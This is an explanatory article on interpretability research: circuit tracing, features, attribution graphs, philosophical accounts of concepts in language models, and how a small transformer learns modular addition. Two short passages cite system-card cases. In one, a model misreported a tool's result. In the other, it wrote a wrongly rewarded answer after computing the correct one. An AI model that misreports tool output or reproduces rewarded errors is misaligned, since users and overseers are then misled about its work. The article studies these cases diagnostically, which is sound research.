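# Do transformer language models form coherent concepts? Evidence from circuits for addition and features shared across languages

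## How do researchers find features and circuits inside a transformer?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current large language models, including those that run ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text and produces a score for every possible next piece of text. Programmers don't write the rules it follows. Instead, training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. The resulting program works, but even its developers can't simply read the weights to see how. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to work out which internal steps lead from a prompt to an answer.

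Researchers are interested partly in whether those steps use coherent concepts. A model that correctly completes "36+59=" might form an internal representation of the number 95 and use it to produce the answer, or it might rely on many unrelated tricks. A model that can give the opposite of "small" in both English and French might use one internal representation of smallness for both languages, or a separate one for each. The evidence researchers cite most often comes from circuits that add numbers and features that respond to the same meaning in several languages. Much of it comes from circuit tracing, a method that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published in March 2025.

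### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, describes this list as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the start the list encodes little more than which token is at that position, and each layer then adds information. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list at the final position by a fixed matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. It picks the next token from those with high scores.

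Attention layers and MLP layers both add to the residual stream. An attention layer moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. For each position, it computes an attention pattern, a set of weights over the preceding positions, and copies information from them in proportion to those weights. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works within a single position and contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function that outputs roughly zero when the sum is negative, and adds the result back to the stream.

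When a model is given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it has to produce the answer at the word "is". Information about Dallas therefore has to reach that position, and only attention layers can move it there.

### From neurons to features

Researchers often can't work out what a single neuron represents by comparing the texts that activate it, because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no apparent connection. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to superposition. The model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it can't give each concept its own neuron and stores them in overlapping directions instead.

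A toy layer with only two neurons shows how that can work. Its activity is a point on a plane. The layer could store two features, one per neuron, or three, as arrows at 120 degrees to one another. When only one of the three is on, at strength 1, the reading along each of the other arrows is −0.5, which a threshold at zero removes. When two are on together, the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well when features seldom occur together, which is true of most things a text can be about. But each neuron now takes part in at least two features, so its activity is hard to interpret on its own.

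Researchers look for features, which in this literature are directions or units in a model's activations that each respond to one describable property of the input or of the upcoming output. Lindsey and colleagues concede that the notion is still fuzzy.

Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained on the activations of the model they want to study. It represents each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set, then uses them to approximate the original list. Training penalises both errors in this approximation and too much feature activity. Because only a few features are active at once, each one tends to correspond to something a person can name.

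A sparse autoencoder identifies the features active at one point in the network. It doesn't show how the features at one layer produce the features at the next, because the MLP's nonlinear neurons lie between them. Researchers can get around this with a transcoder, which is trained to produce the MLP layer's output from the same input, but with sparse features in place of neurons.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a variant, the cross-layer transcoder. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activations of that layer's features are

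$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

where $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is a matrix that the transcoder learns and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up contributions from the features at that layer and at every earlier one:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The second formula makes the transcoder cross-layer. A feature reads the residual stream once and can then write to the output of its own layer and all later ones, so a property that matters over many layers needs only one feature instead of a copy in each. Ameisen and colleagues found that this made the resulting circuits much simpler. The transcoder that Lindsey and colleagues used on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features in total.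 These features are cleaner than neurons but not perfectly clean. For example, one feature that Ameisen and colleagues grouped under "Michael Jordan" in a smaller model fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Jordan.

### From a prompt to an attribution graph

A circuit is a set of connected features (or other model parts) that together carry out one computation. To find one, researchers draw an attribution graph, which shows how features contributed to each other and to the output for a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with an unfinished sentence that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds "Austin". The model might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, as a person would, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

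The work starts with a replacement model, a copy of the original in which the transcoder's features stand in for the MLP neurons. This copy is rough. In an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (They left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the test was harder than ordinary text.)

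They then correct the copy for the prompt under study. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output, they add the difference back as an error node. An error node can't be interpreted and has no incoming edges, so it marks a gap in the explanation. They also run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the scaling factors that keep its numbers in range, and hold both fixed in the copy. The corrected copy, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it doesn't show that the copy reaches "Austin" by the same steps as the original.

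With so much held fixed, the input to each feature becomes a plain sum of contributions from the tokens, error nodes and features that come before it, and each contribution is an edge in the graph. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from one to the other. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 onto a "Texas" feature. The edge is then 2, and if the Texas feature's inputs sum to 5, Dallas supplied two fifths of them. Negative edges are possible too, where one feature holds another down.

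Because the graph relies on borrowed attention patterns, it shows what information moved from "Dallas" to "is", but not why the model attended to "Dallas". Ameisen and colleagues encountered this problem with a made-up acronym. Their model correctly completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that "National" mainly affects where the model attends, which the method leaves out.

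About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning algorithm therefore keeps only the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. At the default settings, this cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain.

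In the last step, researchers label and group the surviving features by hand. They label each feature based on the texts on which it fires and the tokens it promotes, then gather features with the same role into groups, called supernodes. In the acronym prompt, three separate features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the answer, so researchers put the three in one group. Grouping takes judgement, and none of the automatic clustering methods that Ameisen and colleagues tried could cover the range of groupings they needed. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that a full annotation can take one to two researcher-hours. They gave the job to a language model, and its groups scored as well as human ones on automated tests of interpretability, but on arithmetic prompts its labels were too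 coarse to show structure that researchers already knew was there.

For the Dallas prompt, the diagram has two main paths. In one, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which promote a group labelled "say Austin". In the other, "capital" features promote a "say a capital" group, which also promotes "say Austin". The diagram also shows a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, so the two guesses about how the model might answer are compatible.

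### Why a graph needs testing

All this describes the replacement model and is a hypothesis about the real one. The labels are also based on correlation. Researchers label a feature "Texas" because it fires on texts about Texas, but it could fire on all of them without affecting what the model writes, if later layers don't use it. It could also fire alongside another feature that does affect the output.

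A case in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how looking only at which features are active can mislead. A software tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active in the transcript, so a deliberate lie looked possible. But the attribution graph indicated that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that an "ends in 91" feature from that earlier point outweighed an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result. The deception features fired on the tokens after the answer, too late to have produced it.

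To find out what a feature causes, researchers change it in one of several ways and observe the result. Ablation removes a feature or component, typically by setting its activity to zero. Patching copies in activity from another run of the model, such as one on a different prompt. Steering moves the activations up or down a feature's direction by a chosen amount. Lindsey and colleagues mostly steer downwards past zero, clamping a group of features to a negative multiple of their normal values.

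For the Dallas prompt, the researchers first fixed the feature groups and their labels, then inhibited one group at a time in the real Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" mostly unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

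Swapping features gives stronger evidence than suppressing them, because suppression can do damage for many reasons. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph, with "California" where "Texas" had been. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Since the prompt still contained Dallas and did not mention California, this answer is hard to explain unless later layers look up the capital of whichever state the active features represent. Other swaps also worked, though features for places that are not US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly, perhaps because they fit the circuit less naturally.

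Lindsey and colleagues use constrained patching, which guarantees some of the agreement between graph and experiment. The technique holds activity at the altered values up to a chosen layer, and before that layer the features have to respond as the graph predicts. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

The Dallas result holds beyond a single prompt. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions of the same form, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country, and tested Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on them. Their pipeline found a group of features for the middle step in 97 of the questions. Suppressing that group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling the group's activity raised that probability, even on questions the model had got wrong.

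### Which models researchers have traced

The richest published set of traces is still the one Lindsey and colleagues made of Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model. Their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) later announced a free software library for the method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, then reviewed replications on small open models and reported that Gemma-2-2B has both the path through Texas and the shortcut. They also stress that an attribution graph is an "execution trace". It can show how a model computed 57+39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Google DeepMind (2025) released sparse autoencoders and transcoders for its whole Gemma 3 family, up to 27 billion parameters, and *Circuit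 Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends circuit tracing to models that take images as well as text.

The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes attribution graphs built on crosscoders, a related kind of auxiliary network. Anthropic used the graphs to diagnose specific oddities, such as the 491 case. In another case, the model repeatedly calculated that a triangle's area was 24 but then wrote 48, an answer that training had wrongly rewarded. Using the graph, Anthropic traced the 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem.

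## What would count as a coherent concept inside a model?

The Dallas experiments show that Claude 3.5 Haiku has an internal state for Texas and uses it to name a capital. Whether the model has a concept of Texas depends on how we define a concept. On a useful working definition, a coherent concept is an internal state that represents the same thing however it is expressed, relates to other states as that thing relates to other things, and governs the output. The model should also use it in more than one task, because a state that helps to complete only one kind of sentence is closer to a memorised answer. Researchers can test each condition separately.

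### Four testable conditions

A text can refer to an eye with the English word, the French "œil", the phrase "the organ of sight" or the colon in the typed face ":)". A coherent concept needs a state that responds to all of them. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe a feature that comes close. Tarng and colleagues, who found it, report that it fires on descriptions of eyes in several languages, on the characters that stand for eyes in typed faces, and on lines of code that draw eyes. But a feature for faces would fire on most of the same texts, so Beckmann and Queloz also look for specificity, meaning that the feature should activate most strongly only when the thing itself is present. Unconnected states for "eye" and "œil" would count against a coherent concept, and so would a single state that fired just as strongly on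 noses.

An eye also has a lid, belongs to a face and lets its owner see. If a model's state for "eye" has matching relations to other states, it should promote states for blinking and sight much more than states for hearing. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) cite a medical case in which Lindsey and colleagues found such relations. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name one other symptom to ask about. The symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy. Those features activated others for further signs of the disorder, and the model answered "visual disturbances". When the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features, the leading answer became "decreased appetite", which fits a competing diagnosis. In the eye example,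 wrong links would count against coherence, as would links that held in one phrasing and disappeared in another.

People use the same concept of an eye to answer an anatomy question, follow a story in which someone winks, and draw a face. Researchers can test for this kind of reuse in a model by altering its internal state for "eye" during one task and checking whether the same alteration has a matching effect in the others. Separate machinery for each task would count against reuse, even if all the model's answers were correct.

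Lastly, the state has to affect what the model writes. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, and held it at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. Such an extreme setting shows the feature can drive the output, but gives little evidence of how much it does so in ordinary use. A better test would replace the eye state with the state for an ear, at ordinary strength, and check whether the model then wrote about hearing. If the output didn't change, the eye state would be a by-product with no effect on what the model writes.

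### Features, connections and circuits

The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts and aspects connect. They distinguish three kinds of understanding in a model. Conceptual understanding rests on features, which connect the many ways a thing can appear in text. State-of-the-world understanding rests on links between features that record particular facts, such as the link from Michael Jordan to basketball. Principled understanding rests on circuits that replace a collection of memorised facts with a general procedure. A model could have a good feature for eyes and store the fact that owls' eyes face forwards, yet lack a general procedure for working out what someone can see from a given spot.

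Beckmann and Queloz also consider a sceptical objection. Any system that predicts text well will contain internal variables that correlate with things in the world, because efficient prediction requires them, so a variable that correlates with eyes isn't necessarily about eyes. They reply by drawing on philosophers who hold that a variable represents something only if it plays a causal role that helps explain why the system succeeds at its task.

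Another common requirement is that a concept can be misapplied. If the eye feature fires on a pair of headlights, that could be a mistake, or the feature could stand for "eyes or headlights". According to one theory, a state represents whatever a selection process kept it for, and training is a selection process. Under this theory, firing on headlights is an error if training strengthened the feature because it helped predict text about eyes. Researchers seldom know a feature's training history in detail, so they have to infer its function from how later layers use it.

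### Correct outputs from disordered internals

Beckmann and Queloz argue that the pressure to predict well leads a model to form organised features, but good prediction doesn't prove that a model has them. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, that standard training tends to produce disordered internal representations even when a model performs well. A representation is fractured when separate mechanisms handle the same concept in different contexts. It is entangled when mechanisms for unrelated things interfere, so that changing one disturbs the other. The ideal is a unified factored representation, in which each regularity appears once and independent things stay separate.

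Their evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture. Such a network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the picture. Recording a single neuron's activity at every pixel produces another picture, which shows everything that neuron computes, whereas nobody can inspect a language model this completely.

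One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, and the networks that generated the ones a visitor chose became the parents of the next generation. Visitors eventually bred a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a second network with the same layout, gave it random weights, and trained it to reproduce that skull. The resulting skull looks the same as the original, but this network learned it by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps that reduce the error.

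The networks differ greatly inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the eyes, nose, mouth and overall shape. In the trained network, the neurons form an irregular patchwork, and the two halves of the skull match only at the output, after 12 layers. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights in the bred network, one weight opened the mouth and another made the skull wink. The same kind of change in the trained network produced meaningless distortions. Both networks draw eyes, but by the conditions above, only the bred one has something like a concept of an eye.

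The trained network might still be orderly if its features lie along directions and not in single neurons. Kumar and colleagues tried a different set of axes, using principal component analysis (which finds the directions along which activity varies most), and still found disorder. That method can't separate features in superposition, so another of their tests is stronger evidence. They moved the weights in random directions, which doesn't depend on any choice of axes, and the bred skull still changed in meaningful ways while the trained one did not.

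The difference also affects how well a network keeps what it has learned when it is trained further. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) built networks by hand to compute $y = |x|$, the V-shaped function that makes negative numbers positive. In these networks, changing one weight alters the slope of both arms of the V. They then took these networks and others that had learned the function from examples, and repeatedly trained both kinds towards a new slope and back, using only positive numbers. The hand-built networks kept the negative side of the function far better, and the bred picture networks had a similar advantage over trained ones. But the advantage depended on the new training material fitting the network's structure, and a jump to a very different slope could break the symmetry.

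Later experiments suggest that gradient descent doesn't have to produce disordered networks. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) scored networks that generate pictures by the share of their weights that could be disturbed while a vision-language model still recognised the object. Of the pruning methods it compared, only one, which removed near-duplicate neurons, produced scores above zero. The best network depth differed for each picture. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) added a training penalty for internal activity that a small auxiliary network couldn't compress. With this penalty, a transformer learned to solve unseen problems in division modulo 97 (arithmetic that wraps around at 97) in about a twelfth of the usual number of steps.

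It's also unclear how much the original result depended on human breeders. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a repeat of Picbreeder in which vision-language models chose the pictures. One of the resulting networks drew a skull, and changing its weights altered the picture fairly smoothly and mostly left a skull. Its internals were less fractured than those of the trained network, but they didn't separate neatly into parts such as a mouth or eyes that open and close.

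Kumar and colleagues have much weaker evidence for language models. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. That looks like separate machinery for counting different things. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, and Kumar and colleagues accept that it may have acquired one general procedure, or may have covered more cases with a fractured one. Researchers therefore have to examine a model's internals, because the hypothesis is hard to test by behaviour when errors support it but their disappearance doesn't count against it.

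### One content, many mechanisms

Examining a model's internals doesn't settle whether its concepts are coherent if people disagree about what counts as disorder. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by roughly estimating the sum, which Kumar and colleagues cite as a sign of fracture. Queloz and Beckmann disagree, because another pathway supplies the last digit and the two together determine the right answer. They use the term "heuristic exclusion fallacy" for concluding that a whole computation is unsound because it includes a crude shortcut.

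They describe language models as polyphonic, meaning that many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output. They compare a model to a jury in which a new panel arrives each day, reads the notes earlier panels left on a table, and adds its own. The jury delivers one verdict even though no juror grasps the whole case. The table corresponds to the residual stream and each panel to a layer.

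The multiplicity exists at several levels. The Dallas graph shows it among features and connections, since it has a group of Texas features and a shortcut past them. Chen and colleagues found it among whole circuits in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. They searched for a small set of connections that could perform a task with all the others switched off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. Twenty searches produced several sufficient circuits with little overlap. The model therefore contains alternative circuits, although one that works when everything else is off may contribute little when everything is on.

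Queloz and Beckmann conclude that researchers shouldn't expect a concept or skill to have a single location. If a known circuit stays inactive on some prompt, a different circuit may be performing the task. They call assuming otherwise the localisation fallacy. They look for sound circuitry, meaning features, connections and circuits whose structure approximately matches the relevant part of the world and that produce correct answers because of that match. The model must contain this circuitry, the prompt must activate it, the model must apply it correctly, and it must control the output. In their definition, a model understands what it is doing when "its output issues from sound circuitry for the task at hand", and that circuitry can differ from case to case.

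Each requirement can fail while the others hold:

- A transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on Manhattan taxi routes nearly always produced legal turns, but it did badly when they forced detours, and its routes implied impossible streets. They concluded that it was far from having the true map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later recovered an accurate map from its activations and traced the errors to the mechanism that locates the taxi on it. The map was there, but the model applied it incorrectly.
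- Language models contain a circuit that judges whether an argument is valid from its form alone. When the premises are absurd, as in "all apples are vegetations", other mechanisms that respond to content can outweigh it.
- GPT-2, after Eshuijs and colleagues trained it to classify film reviews, was reliable partly because it used actors' names as a cue. Replacing a name often reversed the verdict. Here the output was usually right and the circuitry was unsound.

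Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from its hold. Depth grows with the accuracy and generality of the model's circuitry, while hold is how reliably that circuitry controls the output. A model could have a detailed and accurate representation of eyes that seldom affects what it writes. The distinction is relevant to Potemkin understanding, in which a model explains a rule correctly and then breaks it.

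On this account, a model can have several eye features and still meet the condition of reuse, as long as the features track the same thing and lead to compatible answers. The concept would be fractured if, depending on the wording, one feature led the model to treat an octopus's eyes as eyes and another led it to deny that octopuses have any. A drawback of this account is that a failed search can hardly ever show that a model lacks a concept, since an undiscovered circuit could always be at work. Negative claims need other evidence, such as an unsound mechanism that demonstrably controls the answer.

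### Does a state have a meaning of its own?

All these tests treat an internal state as having its own content. Holists about meaning hold that a representation gets its meaning only from its relations to other representations. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) defends a holist view of how language models capture meaning. A model represents each word as a point in a space of many dimensions, where words with similar meanings lie close together. Grindrod holds that a point's location has no meaning by itself, because another model could arrange its space quite differently. On this view, two models capture the same meaning of "eye" to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both.

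Sparse autoencoders seem to support a rival view, in which meanings have parts. An autoencoder rebuilds the model's activity by adding features together, so perhaps the model represents "king" by combining features such as "royal" and "masculine", each with its own meaning. Grindrod replies that being able to rebuild the activity from features doesn't make those features parts of the meaning. Someone could print each English word on its own sheet of paper, cut each sheet into ten strips, and reuse some of the strips to rebuild other words. The strips would be parts of the printed words, but they wouldn't mean anything.

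The features don't look much like basic ingredients either. Grindrod used an autoencoder trained on a one-layer transformer to examine the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. Of the four features that stood out, one responds to "grow" and its forms, one to verbs ending in "-ing", one mostly to first-person language and one to verbs involving the body. The "grow" feature supplies nearly all the core meaning, so the others add little.

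Larger autoencoders often learn features that are further from basic meanings. Training rewards them for using few features at once, so they may replace separate features for "blue" and "square" with a single feature for blue squares. For the same reason, a feature for women's names may stop responding to "Lily" once that name has its own feature. This complicates the test across surface forms, because if an eye feature fired on every eye except a cat's, the gap might come from the autoencoder rather than the model.

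Grindrod concludes that features belong in the same network of similarities as words and are not the components of word meanings. But a network needs separate nodes, and a continuous space always has another direction between any two, which would give infinitely many features. Grindrod answers that nothing meaningful should lie halfway between a feature for salt and one for air conditioning. This is an intuition about meaning, and researchers would have to check whether it holds for models.

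Holism allows that models have coherent concepts, but it makes a concept's relations to other concepts the main condition. A holist can explain why California features could replace Texas features in the Dallas prompt, because both stand in the same relation to a capital. Holism also sets a stricter standard for concepts shared across languages. If one feature fired on both "eye" and "œil" but led to quite different associations in English and French, a holist would say the two languages share only part of a concept.

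### Is a statistical description enough?

Deflationists question whether anyone needs to talk about concepts or understanding in models. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defines deflationism as the view that it is never accurate or appropriate to attribute mental states to language models, though many commentators deny only a particular capacity, such as understanding what words mean. As Beckmann and Queloz present the view, a model learns which words tend to follow which, so it completes "The best pet is a" with "dog" because that is a frequent continuation, without needing to understand what a dog is. Deflationists can add that this explanation should be preferred because it is the simplest.

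The evidence is against the claim that models use only surface patterns between words. Word counts don't explain why the feature swap made the model answer "Sacramento". But a deflationist can accept that result and still argue that the arithmetic turning a prompt into probabilities is already a complete description of the model, so words such as "understanding" add nothing to it.

Queloz and Beckmann answer this with what they call the reintroduction argument. They imagine a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling patient and has to decide whether to trust its diagnosis. The mathematical description doesn't help, because it applies equally to good and bad diagnoses. A score of 95% on a medical benchmark isn't enough, because the model may have used shortcuts that fail on unusual cases. The doctor could ask how the model has done on similar patients, but which patients are similar depends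 on the disease she is trying to identify. So she needs to know about the process that produced the answer, such as whether it responds to the disease's causes or stays the same under irrelevant changes in the description of the patient. Philosophers have used these same properties to say what understanding is. Queloz and Beckmann argue that a deflationist who relies on them has reintroduced the concept of understanding under another name.

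The step from track records to internal processes can be challenged. Computational reliabilism is a theory of when people are justified in believing a computer's output. According to *Beyond transparency* (2025), the justification comes from indicators outside the algorithm, including performance metrics, formal methods, and the expertise of the people who build and maintain it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that a reliable process gives its user reasons to act on its outputs, though further evidence can override them. Doctors rely on blood tests in this way without assuming that the analyser understands blood.

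A deflationist can also use the link between understanding and trust to support their view. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) suggests that people developed the concept of understanding as an efficient proxy for robust competence, because they constantly have to decide whom to rely on. But a proxy is most useful when competence is hard to measure directly. An examiner can ask a trainee doctor only a limited number of questions, while a developer can run a model on a million cases, change the wording and look for where it fails. With that much direct evidence of competence, the developer may not need the proxy.

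Queloz and Beckmann can repeat that nobody knows which of the million cases resemble the puzzling patient, but their own method has a similar problem. An attribution graph covers one prompt, so a researcher who expects the same circuitry to govern the next prompt has to judge that the two prompts are alike. Queloz and Beckmann's definition allows for this by tying understanding to a stated range of cases, but only further testing can establish that range.

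The reintroduction argument works against anyone who thinks only a model's outputs matter. The two skull networks draw the same picture, so no test of the picture can tell them apart, yet only one can vary it sensibly. But the argument doesn't show that we need the word "understanding". An engineer can ask whether a bridge will stand under untried loads, and what its strength depends on, without crediting the bridge with understanding. Queloz and Beckmann would say that a deflationist who makes all the same distinctions about a model has conceded the debate, though by then the two sides disagree mainly about the word "understanding".

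*Deflating Deflationism* defends a middle position that accepts claims about a model's mind when they make few metaphysical demands. The claim that a model has a coherent concept, as defined above, makes few such demands, because the conditions concern what a state responds to, how it relates to other states, where the model uses it and what it causes. None of them requires conscious experience. A deflationist could accept that a model has a coherent concept of an eye and still deny that it understands anything.

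## How does a small transformer learn modular addition?

The circuit that researchers understand best comes from a model far smaller than Claude that does only modular addition. This is addition that wraps around at a fixed number, the modulus, as hours do on a clock, where a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Researchers can check, almost weight by weight, whether the model's internal states relate to each other as numbers do and whether those states control the output. But because the model has only one task and one way of writing each number, researchers can't use it to test whether a concept survives rewording or carries over to other tasks.

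### Memorising first, generalising later

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer to add modulo 113. The input is three tokens, "a b =", where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 112. The correct output is the remainder when a + b is divided by 113, so for 70 and 60 it is 17. The model receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 71 comes after 70.

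There are 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained the model on 30% of them, about 3,800, and kept the rest for testing. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs, with weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Weights therefore stay large only where this reduces the error enough to counteract the shrinking.

The model soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the test pairs, as it would if it had memorised the answers. Then, after around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking. Memorisation can't explain how the model correctly answered almost 9,000 pairs it had never seen.

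### The Clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the model added. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) later named the model's method the Clock algorithm.

If the numbers from 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, adding two of them modulo 113 means adding their angles. For example, 70 is at 223.0 degrees and 60 is at 191.2 degrees. Their sum is 414.2 degrees, a full turn plus 54.2 degrees, which is the position of 17. Wrapping around needs no separate step because a full turn leads back to the same point.

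The model uses several such circles at once. On the circle of frequency $k$, each number is $k$ places further round than the one before it, so the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The model stores this position as two coordinates, $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, which together make up a Fourier feature. It can't add the angles directly, since it has only their coordinates, but two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum. If $\alpha$ is the angle of $a$ and $\beta$ the angle of $b$, then

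$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

The model then has to compare this position with the position of every candidate answer $c$, which sits at an angle $\gamma = w_k c$. A third identity does that:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma$$

For any given $c$, the values $\cos\gamma$ and $\sin\gamma$ are constants that the model can keep in its output weights, so this last step is just a weighted sum. Adding up the frequencies gives each candidate its score:

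$$S(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

When $c$ is the right answer, every cosine in the sum equals 1.

A single frequency would be enough in principle, since only the right answer scores exactly 1, but the margin would be tiny. At $k = 1$, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. At $k = 40$, the same wrong answer scores about −0.61, but an answer that is off by 17 scores 0.994. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so a few of them together can single out the right answer by a wider margin.

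The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table gives the score at each frequency for the right answer and for three wrong ones, if all five count equally. (In the real network, some count for more than others.)

| Frequency $k$ | Right answer | Off by 1 | Off by 8 | Off by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
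| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | −2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

Frequency 14 barely distinguishes the right answer from one that is off by 8 or 16, but the other frequencies compensate. Of the wrong answers, those off by 16 score closest to the right answer's 5.

### Evidence from the weights and from ablations

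Nanda and colleagues found the circles with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The weights that turn number tokens into activations used only six of the 56 frequencies possible for this modulus to any significant degree, and later parts of the network used five. The weights from the neurons to the answer scores were almost entirely made up of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The neurons' activity along those directions closely matched the sine and cosine of $w_k(a+b)$, as the algorithm requires, with each formula explaining over 90% of the variation.

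The identities require the network to multiply a function of $a$ by a function of $b$, and attention can do some of this multiplication. An attention layer has several heads, which run in parallel with separate parameters, and each head multiplies the information it copies by an attention weight. In two of this model's four heads, the information and the attention weight varied at the same frequency, which gives the kind of product the identities require. The other two heads mainly made the circles larger.

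Periodic weights could still be a by-product, so the ablations are more important evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the answer scores considerably raised the loss (the measure of error used in training). Removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing all the others at once cut the loss by 70%. Deleting the ten directions from the neurons' activity made the model do worse than guessing uniformly at random.

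Reducing the network to the proposed algorithm improved its performance, which suggests that most of what the algorithm leaves out was noise. Explanations usually perform worse than the networks they explain. For example, the replacement models used in circuit tracing are much less accurate than the language models they imitate.

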